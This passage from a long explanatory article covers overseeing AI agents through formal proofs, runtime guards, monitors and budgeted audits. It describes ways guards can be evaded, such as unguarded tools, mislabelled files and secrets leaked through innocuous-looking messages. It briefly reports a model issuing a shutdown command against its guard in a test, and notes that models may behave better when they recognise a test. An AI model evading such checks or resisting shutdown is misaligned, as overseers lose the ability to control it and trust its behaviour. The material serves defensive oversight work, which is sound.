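The sentence classifiers are the closest of these tasks to an agent's work. One tries to recognise when a person is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30. They reworded the sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A proof would show that the small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. It wouldn't cover the language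 model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. Even with these limits, 61% of the queries turned out to be false, meaning the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box.

Nobody has shown how to scale this kind of verification up to an agent with hundreds of billions of parameters. Speed is one obstacle, and specifying what to prove is another. An overseer would want to prove something like "the model never obeys instructions planted by an attacker", which would require defining exactly which of all possible texts contain such instructions.

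Verifiers also produce errors. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. That test could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples. ACT had ten faulty results on other networks, so some of its transformer proofs may be false, although its method may simply suit transformers.

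Some errors arise because verification algorithms usually treat a network's values as exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Ladner and colleagues explain that rounding can decide whether a case very close to the limit counts as a violation. The proof applies to the network with exact values, which may differ slightly from the one the computer runs.

### Proving the agent's code correct

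When an agent writes software, the overseer can require a proof for each program rather than prove that the agent always writes good code. Verifying the programs is easier because ordinary code has a precise meaning and is usually far less complex than a neural network.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of automatic proof support, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in Rust, a widely used language, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. The number of tasks differed between languages, so some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. On pure Dafny verification, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

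These results already suggest that AI is removing much of the labour that made seL4 so expensive, and models have improved in the year since. Verification tools are also getting easier to build. A researcher and a colleague at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 queries to the winner's 3,164, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it.

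But the models in the vericoding benchmark were given complete specifications. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of customers, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a language model could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. If a model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, a person still has to judge whether the specification captures what the user wanted. As proofs take less work, specifications therefore become a larger share of the total work.

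### Why checking a proof is cheap

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by going through the list once and confirming that each step follows the rules. Finding a proof is much harder because someone has to choose the steps. If there are ten plausible choices at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible lists, but checking a finished one takes 20 operations. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. People need to trust only that code, so the proof can come from an untrusted language model.

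When two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers check the claim by running the network once on that input. A claim that no such input exists can't be checked as simply unless the tool also produces a proof, which Ladner and colleagues hope to require in future competitions.

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference to move the cost of verification from the person who runs a program to the person who supplies it. Their method, called proof-carrying code, has four steps:

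1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of the computer's memory.
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out, from the program and the policy, exactly what the proof has to show.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof shows this, and only then does the recipient run the program.

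The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. If someone changes the program after writing the proof, step 3 produces a different statement. Either the old proof fails, or it still works because the changed program also follows the policy.

An overseer could ask an agent to supply such a proof with each program it writes. If checking a proof took one second on a computer that costs 36 cents an hour, 100,000 checks would cost $10, the price of a single full check in the example service. But the overseer's organisation often pays for the agent's computing too, including the search for proofs. In that case, it saves money only if the agent finds proofs more cheaply than people could.

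The agent also has to find the proof. Suppose 100,000 of the service's weekly actions are harmless programs and the agent finds a proof for 82% of them, the Dafny rate. The overseer would have to block the other 18,000 or check them some other way, and 18,000 is nearly twice the monitor's 9,999 false alarms. The number could be much lower for a simple policy, such as staying inside one folder, which should be easier to prove than full correctness. A missing proof is still poor evidence of harm, since a harmless program can be hard to prove safe.

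### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about a program's code can't show what the program does to people, markets or hospitals. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of highly capable AI should also have to provide guarantees about these effects. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

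The paper's main argument is that testing isn't good enough for systems that could do great harm. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. An attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a model that testers would have almost no chance of triggering, or a model could recognise a test and behave well only during it. The paper compares AI to early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

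The comparison with bridges helps the proposal's supporters because engineers know the relevant physics very well, but critics doubt that anyone can know enough about the rest of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that one such proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists still don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

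Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or certain. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Where people are unpredictable, it can list a range of possible actions, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe whichever they choose. The file program's model already does this by letting the agent take any action at any time, so the proof holds even if the agent is malicious.

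The world model can also include an estimate of its own errors. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This makes the uncertainty explicit, but the guarantee weakens quickly on long tasks. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, it holds with at least 90% probability over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the value of $\epsilon$, and the evidence would have to come largely from observation, which the proposal was meant to improve on.

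Their second reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI could cause a catastrophe through complicated plans only if it could predict the world well. This is the weakest of the replies, since the verifier needs a model that people can inspect. The reply shows at most that a sufficiently capable AI could have an accurate model somewhere in its parameters, where people might be unable to read or check it.

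They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and an overseer can then check whether those assumptions still hold. In the paper's design for a self-driving car, runtime monitors do this and switch to a simpler backup system when an assumption fails. The guarantee then depends partly on the monitors, which can miss a failed assumption.

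A proof also can't show that the specification matches what people want, because their wishes aren't written in mathematics. The corrected file program never deletes a file without approval, but it might still let the agent overwrite a file with blanks, or give a file a misleading name before the user approves its deletion. Either would defeat the purpose of the rule without breaking it. An agent that searches hard for ways to finish its task is more likely to find such gaps.

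Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is very hard to define, and that a proxy that normally tracks it may stop doing so once an AI optimises for the proxy. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need an exact statement of the goal at some point, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. Monitoring is a partial exception, because a human or AI reviewer can apply a loosely worded policy to a case its author never imagined, though not always correctly. More convincingly, they suggest letting AI systems criticise a proposed specification and look for cases where two versions disagree. This would help people find gaps, but it couldn't prove that none remained.

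The paper also suggests starting with narrow properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right password, or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain listed pathogens. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between the second property and a broader guarantee of safety. A machine can compare a request with a list without any model of biology, but guaranteeing that it never makes anything dangerous would require the microbiology that the critics consider centuries away.

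Another possibility is to replace the neural network with code that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a system that studied a small network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the method it used. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, but he also proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, as it is to sell untested drugs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but says developers who offered only such software couldn't compete with those who offered generally capable AI. No one has extracted readable code for everything a large language model does, so for now this objection applies to most of what agents are useful for.

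This debate supports using proofs today for the parts of a system that people can describe exactly, including small components that control an agent's actions. No one can yet formally verify whether an agent's email will upset a customer.

### Testing and the quality of the tests

When a proof would take too much work, engineers usually turn to tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a program takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255, a tester can try all 65,536 combinations, and the result is as conclusive as a proof. Two 64-bit numbers have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ combinations, which is too many to try. "Exhaustive" testing of real software therefore nearly always means trying a large sample of inputs, chosen by someone who tries to think of every important case.

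A set of tests is also a specification, written as examples instead of general rules. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how hard these examples are to get right. Both concerned SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an AI has to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project. The AI sees a description of the problem but not the tests. Its code must pass new tests for the change and old ones that check that everything else still works.

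The first audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems. Before its release in 2024, three experts had independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company later selected 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, but those 82 alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

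In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

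OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators, whose findings a researcher reviewed, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This lower range counts only tasks that no fair attempt could pass.

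Most of these faults make the tests reject good work, which would waste an overseer's time and money. Tests that accept bad work are more dangerous. The engineers identified the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks as tests that an incomplete solution could pass, while the AI investigators found this in only 4.1%. The true share may be higher, because when a model passes a weak test, there is no failure to investigate.

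Neither audit measured how well tests detect deliberate harm. The original programmers also wrote many of the tests to confirm one change, not to judge every possible solution, so an overseer who writes tests for a specific agent could do better. But the audits suggest it was optimistic to assume that the full check in the example service never labels a harmless action harmful. If it mislabeled just 1% of harmless actions, checking everything would produce 9,999 false alarms a week, exactly as many as the monitor, for $10 million instead of $1,000.

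## Guards that are proved once and run on every action

Proofs are practical for small programs, and a small program can control what a much larger one does. An overseer can leave the agent unverified and put a guard between the agent and its tools. A guard is a small component that can block or replace each proposed action before it takes effect. If engineers prove that the guard always enforces a rule, the agent can't break that rule through those tools. Engineers only need to prove this once, and running the guard usually takes very little computation per action.

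Engineers designed guards for aircraft and other machines long before language models could take actions. In the Simplex architecture, a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one brings the machine close to danger. In shielding, the untrusted agent stays in control, but the guard removes or replaces its unsafe actions.

### Simplex

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow, simple sorter is correct, but a much faster one is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast one under three conditions. It may only rearrange the items, so it can't return an empty list. A checker goes through its output once to confirm the order, and a timer limits how long it can take. If the fast sorter is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.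 The final list is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorter's work.

A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell in advance whether it is the right command. Simplex checks only whether the trusted controller could still keep the system safe afterwards:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out which states the command could lead to before the next check.
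3. If the trusted controller could keep the system safe from all those states, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.
5. When the system has recovered, the decision module can return control to the untrusted controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from there. A state can still be safe without being recoverable. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at its top speed of 20 metres per second, and the trusted controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres it hasn't crashed yet, but the controller can't stop it in time. If the decision module checks once a second whether to switch to the trusted controller, the car can travel another 20 metres between checks. The module therefore has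 to switch at the first check that finds the car less than 60 metres from the cliff.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the choice of when to switch as the step the whole design depends on. The choice is difficult because the system crashes if the decision module switches too late, but if it switches too early, the trusted controller runs most of the time and the better one is largely unused.

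The trusted backup controller doesn't have to be good at the task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The Boeing 777 has a more capable backup. According to Sha, it uses control laws from the older 747, and the modern controller should keep the plane within the limits that the backup can handle. Engineers may not need to prove the backup correct in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced that proof with checks during operation, and proved that the system stays safe even when both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands.

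For a software agent, the simplest backup is to stop and ask a person. This works if stopping is safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some records in neither. A better backup would be a small verified program that restores the original database. The guard would then let the agent delete records only while a complete copy of that database exists, because the program could not restore it otherwise.

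The guarantee also depends on the guard continuing to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the trusted controller must run correctly in every cycle, so a crash in the operating system they share can make the whole system unsafe. Sha adds that faults in the untrusted part must not be able to corrupt either component. This is a serious requirement for agents that can run code. A guard running with the agent's own permissions would have been a target of the shutdown command that OpenAI's model issued in the replay test.

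### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) calculate in advance which actions are safe in each situation. Engineers first write the safety rule as an automaton, a set of states and the events that move the system between them. They also write a simplified model of everything the environment might do after each action.

Software combines the model and the rule into a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The software finds all the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

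Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, so opening it could add 6 litres before anyone can close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until there are at least 4. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

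The shield blocks nothing else, so the agent can learn whatever pattern of opening and closing uses the least energy. But the guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent to propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. A language-model agent can write any command, so nobody can list all the safe ones. An overseer can still restrict whole tools in advance, for example by removing the email tool after the agent has read a confidential file, but the shield can check individual commands only after the agent proposes them.

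A shield that replaces actions during training also affects what the agent learns. If the agent receives the reward earned by the safe replacement, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe action. Penalising the agent for the proposal does discourage it, but doesn't guarantee it will stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

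### Which rules a guard can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a guard can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's actions and stop the program before a bad one. A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

"Nothing is sent outside after a secret file is read, unless approved" is a rule of this kind. Suppose that each approval covers one message, and that reading another secret file cancels an unused approval. The automaton then has four states, and any event without an arrow leaves the state unchanged:

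```
         read secret              user approves
 CLEAN --------------> RESTRICTED --------------> APPROVED
                        |      ^                     |
           send outside |      |  send outside,      |
                        v      |  or read secret     |
                    VIOLATION  +---------------------+
```

The guard keeps track of the current state and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. Here it handles a short run by an agent that works in a company's payroll office:

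| Event | State before | Guard's decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a supplier | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| Reads the salary file | Clean | Allow | Restricted |
| Emails the supplier again | Restricted | Block | Restricted |
| User approves the email | Restricted | None needed | Approved |
| Emails the supplier again | Approved | Allow | Restricted |
| Emails a second supplier | Restricted | Block | Restricted |

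The guard has to store only which of three states it is in, so each check takes the same time after a million actions as after ten. But the automaton would still let the agent get approval for one message and send another, much as the buggy program in the earlier example accepted approval for file A and deleted file B. To prevent this, the guard also has to record which message the user approved.

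Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined three verdicts that a monitor can give on an unfinished run. If $u$ is the run so far and $\varphi$ is the rule, the verdict is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if every possible continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\
\text{false} & \text{if no possible continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\
\text{not yet known} & \text{otherwise.}
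\end{cases}
$$

For the rule about secret files, the verdict is "not yet known" after every row of the table, because the agent could still break the rule later. Without the guard, the verdict would have become "false" at the third event and stayed there. By contrast, the verdict for a rule such as "the agent asks for approval at least once" becomes "true" as soon as the agent asks, but can never become "false" while the agent is running.

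No finite run can prove or refute the rule "every ticket is eventually closed", so a monitor can never reach a definite verdict on it, however long it runs. An agent with 500 open tickets (customers' requests for help) might still close them all tomorrow, and an agent that has closed every ticket might open another and never close it.

The overseer can add a deadline, such as "every ticket is closed within 24 hours". The verdict then becomes "false" as soon as a ticket has been open for 24 hours. The guard still can't enforce this rule by blocking actions, because the agent breaks it by doing nothing. The guard could warn a person after 23 hours. It could also close the ticket itself, if it can add actions, but the customer would still have the problem.

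The rule "outputs do not depend on the secret" is harder in a different way, because a single run can't show whether the agent has followed it. Suppose an agent knows whether a company will close its factory, and it sends a supplier the harmless-looking message "Let's meet on Tuesday." The message reveals the secret to anyone who knows that the agent would have written "Wednesday" if the factory were staying open. Schneider's guard can't detect this violation because it sees only one run, and finding the violation requires comparing two.

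One way to compare the runs is to give a second copy of the agent a false secret and check whether both copies write the same message. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so both copies have to use the same random numbers. A match shows only that the message is the same for those two secrets. A secret made up of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible versions to compare.

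A stricter design sends outsiders only what the second copy writes. Those messages can't depend on the true secret, because the second copy never had access to it. This roughly doubles the computation, and the messages will be wrong whenever the agent needs the true secret to do its work.

If the overseer removes the exception for approval, the rule about secret files can replace the harder-to-check requirement that nothing the agent sends depends on the secret. Anything the agent sends before reading the secret can't depend on it, and the agent can send nothing afterwards. A simple guard can enforce this, but it will also block every later message that has nothing to do with the secret. Many guards likewise enforce a stricter rule that is easy to check in place of the one the overseer wants.

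### Guards for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules that are applied before each agent action. Each rule specifies a triggering event, such as a bank transfer, and conditions to check, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family. It also specifies what to do if the conditions hold, for example stop the agent, ask the user, run a chosen action or have the language model reconsider. Nobody has proved that the small programs that check the conditions are correct.

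Wang and colleagues tested it on 750 requests to run risky code, for which they had written 25 rules by hand. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. They report a detection rate above 90%, which matches the results if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. Detection still varied a lot between categories. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which can leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

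The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless. The test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. A separate test on a robot agent did include safe tasks. The rules stopped the agent from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed pouring only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 dangerous scenarios.

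Checking the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, which ran for about 25 seconds per task. To avoid writing rules by hand, Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, generate them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples o1 had seen. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns against accepting rules written by a language model without formally checking them, because a small error can undermine the guarantee.

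*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds that formal check. A user states a rule in ordinary language, and a language model writes a short program to enforce it, along with a formal statement of what the program has to do. The system then prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, tests the program and tries to prove that it meets the formal statement. If the proof fails, the model receives a counterexample or an error report and tries again. The finished program runs before each of the agent's actions.

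In tests with attacks on ten kinds of agent, VeriGuard reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. Without it, attacks on agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 52% of the time on average. An ordinary language model that received the same information and judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40% of their tasks under that model, compared with 63% under VeriGuard.

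The experiment also can't show how much the proof contributed to security. Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, and the attack rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still stop a rare attack that the test didn't include, but finding out would require a harder test.

What the guard does after it detects a violation made a large difference. The table shows the average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

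| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and request a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Request a new plan and block the suspicious call | 0% | 63.3% |

With only an explanation, the agent can still continue the attack, while with only a block, it often can't finish the legitimate part of the task. Combining the two gave the best result on both measures.

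VeriGuard's main weakness is that its proof covers only the program that makes the decision. For each check, a language model extracts the facts the program needs, such as an email's recipients, from the agent's text. In one of the paper's examples, the text gives a person's name but no address, and the expected output includes an address for her. If the model supplies the wrong address, the verified program will still follow its rule but apply it to the wrong recipient. These model calls also make each check slower and more expensive than applying a fixed rule.

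*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) takes a statistical approach. Its software records how often each action moves the agent from one stage of its work to another. It uses these records to build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome after each action. A model checker then calculates quantities such as the agent's chance of success, and repeats the calculation as new records arrive.

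For example, suppose the records show that each attempt to repair a bug succeeds 20% of the time, ends with the agent giving up 10% of the time and leads to another attempt 70% of the time. Only the first two outcomes end the task, so the agent will eventually succeed with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. It will make an average of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, attempts. The overseer can set an alert for when the probability of success falls too low or the average number of attempts rises too high.

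These results are exact for the learned model, but the model is only an estimate. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the example service, there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 actions will include no harmful ones. A model learned only from those actions would put the probability of harm at zero. AgentGuard is better suited to common problems, such as an agent that keeps repeating itself. It is still a proof of concept: Koohestani shows how to connect it to a program-repair agent but doesn't measure how many failures it catches or how much it slows the agent down. Developers also have to define the stages by hand.

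AgentVerify, described in an unreviewed preprint, uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. One such rule is that a person must approve every high-risk action before the agent takes it. A monitor checks some of the rules during the run, taking 0.4 milliseconds per step, and a slower analyser checks all of them afterwards. In a test of only 15 scenarios, the analyser missed 2 of the 15 violations, while simple checks before and after each action missed 3.

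The fast monitor missed 14 violations. The preprint's explanation is that these violations stretched over more steps than the monitor was set to track. That can't be the whole reason, because the monitor also missed most of the easy violations, which took only one step. These results are too weak to support a general conclusion about temporal rules, but they show that precise rules don't guarantee a good monitor.

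### What a proved guard can miss

A guard can enforce its rules only on actions that pass through it. If it checks the agent's email tool but not its web browser, the agent can still upload secret files through the browser. The overseer has to block every other route, and the isolation meant to do this can fail, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

The guard also needs the right labels for events. The automaton for secret files works only if someone has marked the salary file as secret. If an employee saved an unmarked copy last month, the agent can read it and email it while the guard remains in its "clean" state. The proof would still be valid because it shows only that the guard responds correctly to the labels it receives. A simple comparison can be enough to label events by file path, but labeling them by a category such as "confidential information" may require a language model, which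 can make the same kinds of error as any other monitor.

The guards also let through harm that no rule describes. The payroll guard would let the agent pay everyone the wrong salary, since that involves no outside message. Writing more rules helps, but the specification gap applies to those rules too, and each one can block harmless work.

If the guard's rules in the example service cover 60 of the week's 100 harmful actions, and it gets the right labels for 95% of those, it stops 57. At AgentSpec's 2.8 milliseconds per check, a million checks would take about 47 minutes of computing, which costs 28 cents at 36 cents an hour. Even with the cost of writing and proving the rules, the guard could be very good value.

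The other 43 harmful actions get past the guard, so the overseer also needs the monitor. If the monitor's recall on them is still 80%, it catches about 34 and raises the same 9,999 false alarms. Only about one flag in 292 is then correct, down from one in 126, because the guard has already removed many of the harmful actions the monitor would have caught.

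## Using cheap screening to decide where to spend on expensive checks

The overseer of the example service can use $1,000 of monitoring to select which actions get a full check, instead of spending $10 million to check them all. The monitor flags 10,079 actions a week. Checking only those costs $100,790, or $101,790 including the monitor. The flagged actions include 80 harmful ones, and the full check finds 99% of these, an average of 79.2. Each one costs about $1,285 to find, compared with roughly $101,000 when the overseer checks everything.

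### When a full check is worth its price

A full check is worth paying for if

$$p \times r \times D > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful given the monitor's verdict, $r$ is the full check's recall, $D$ is the damage the overseer avoids by catching a harmful action, and $c$ is the price of the check.

In the example, a flagged action is harmful with probability 80/10,079, or about 0.8%. A $10 check on it pays if a harmful action would do more than about $1,273 of damage. An unflagged action is harmful with probability 20/989,921, or about one in 49,500. Checking all the unflagged actions would cost about $9.9 million and find 19.8 more harmful ones, so it pays only if each harmful action would do at least $500,000 of damage.

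The monitor is therefore useful only if the damage from a harmful action is between roughly $1,300 and $500,000. Below that range, even flagged actions aren't worth checking. Above it, the overseer should check every action whether or not the monitor flags it, so the monitor saves nothing. If a typical harmful action leaks a password and costs $20,000 to fix, the overseer should check only the flagged actions.

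The cost of a full check, $c$, must include the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and each mistake costs $200, this adds about $2 to the cost of each check, because nearly every action checked is harmless.

### Spending a fixed budget

Many overseers have a fixed budget or a fixed number of reviewers, so they can't check everything that passes this test. They need to know which actions to check first. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio of the monitor's verdict:

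$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

A flag in the example has a likelihood ratio of 80%/1% = 80, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 20%/99%, or about 0.2. Multiplying the odds of harm before the verdict by the verdict's likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to 80 to 9,999, or about 1 to 125.

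Suppose an overseer is willing to check a certain share of the harmless actions by mistake. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, no selection method catches more harmful actions than choosing those with the highest likelihood ratios.

To see why, suppose the monitor gives three scores instead of a simple flag. The high and medium scores together make up the original flags:

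| Score | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Likelihood ratio | Cost per harmful action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | $212 |
| Medium | 30 | 8,999 | 33 | $3,040 |
| Low | 20 | 989,901 | 0.2 | $500,000 |

If an overseer is checking medium scores while some high scores go unchecked, the overseer can replace some medium-score checks with high-score checks and keep the number of harmless actions checked the same. High scores have 15 times as many harmful actions per harmless one as medium scores do, so the swap always catches more harmful actions. Once no such swaps remain, the overseer is checking the scores with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless actions first.

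The lemma limits the number of harmless actions checked, whereas a budget limits all checks. The order of checking is the same under both limits because every check costs $10 and a higher ratio always means a higher probability of harm. A budget of $50,000 pays for 5,000 checks. The overseer should use 1,050 on all the actions with high scores and 3,950 on randomly chosen actions with medium scores, which finds 62.5 harmful actions on average. Checking 5,000 randomly chosen flagged actions would find 39.3, and checking 5,000 randomly chosen actions from the whole week would find 0.5.

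This order changes if some harmful actions do more damage than others, or if some actions cost more to check. The overseer should then rank actions by $prD/c$, the damage avoided per dollar. A command with a medium score that could erase a customer database may deserve a check before a draft email with a high score.

The highest scores also have to go to harmful actions. The probe that Gao tested generally scored harmful attempts above harmless ones, but at its strictest setting it caught none of the harmful attempts. An overseer with the budget for only a few checks would have used them all on harmless actions.

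### Estimating what the monitor misses

The overseer could also give a full check to a random 5% of the unflagged actions. These 49,496 weekly checks would cost about $495,000 and find one harmful action on average. Each catch again costs about $500,000, because the randomly selected actions are no more likely to be harmful than the other unflagged ones. Audits can deter an agent that responds to being caught, but if the agent's behaviour is fixed, they are mainly useful here for estimating how much harm the monitor misses.

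Each harmful action found in a 5% sample suggests that the monitor missed about 20. This estimate is very uncertain when harm is rare. If the monitor missed 20 harmful actions in a week, the audit would have a 36% chance of finding none of them. After an audit that found nothing, the overseer could be 95% confident only that the monitor had missed fewer than 60, so its recall could be anywhere from about 57% to 100%.

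Twelve weeks of audits would cost $5.9 million and find about 12 harmful actions, narrowing the range to roughly 70% to 88%. It would be cheaper to sample heavily just below the monitor's threshold, where harm is more common, and lightly elsewhere. The overseer then weights each finding to account for how likely that action was to be sampled. The light sampling is still necessary because the monitor may detect nothing suspicious in some harmful actions.

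### How the base rate changes the result

The base rate has little effect on the weekly bill but a large effect on what the overseer gets for it:

| Harmful actions per million | Cost of monitor and checks on flags | Harmful actions found | Cost per harmful action found | Cost of each further one among unflagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $101,079 | 7.9 | $12,762 | $5 million |
| 100 | $101,790 | 79.2 | $1,285 | $500,000 |
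| 1,000 | $108,900 | 792 | $138 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $180,000 | 7,920 | $23 | $5,000 |

In the first three rows, false alarms trigger most of the checks, so the overseer pays about the same for a very safe agent as for one that causes 100 times as much harm. Other safeguards also leave fewer harmful actions to find, as a safer agent does. After the guard in the previous section stops 57 of the 100 harmful actions, the overseer pays about $2,975 for each remaining one that the monitor and full check find.

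An overseer who estimates the base rate from tests may get it wrong. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests would have overstated how dangerous these models were. A model could also behave better when it recognises a test, and then the overseer would set aside too little money for checks. A random audit of real activity avoids both errors, but it is expensive for the reasons above.

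### When both checks make the same mistakes

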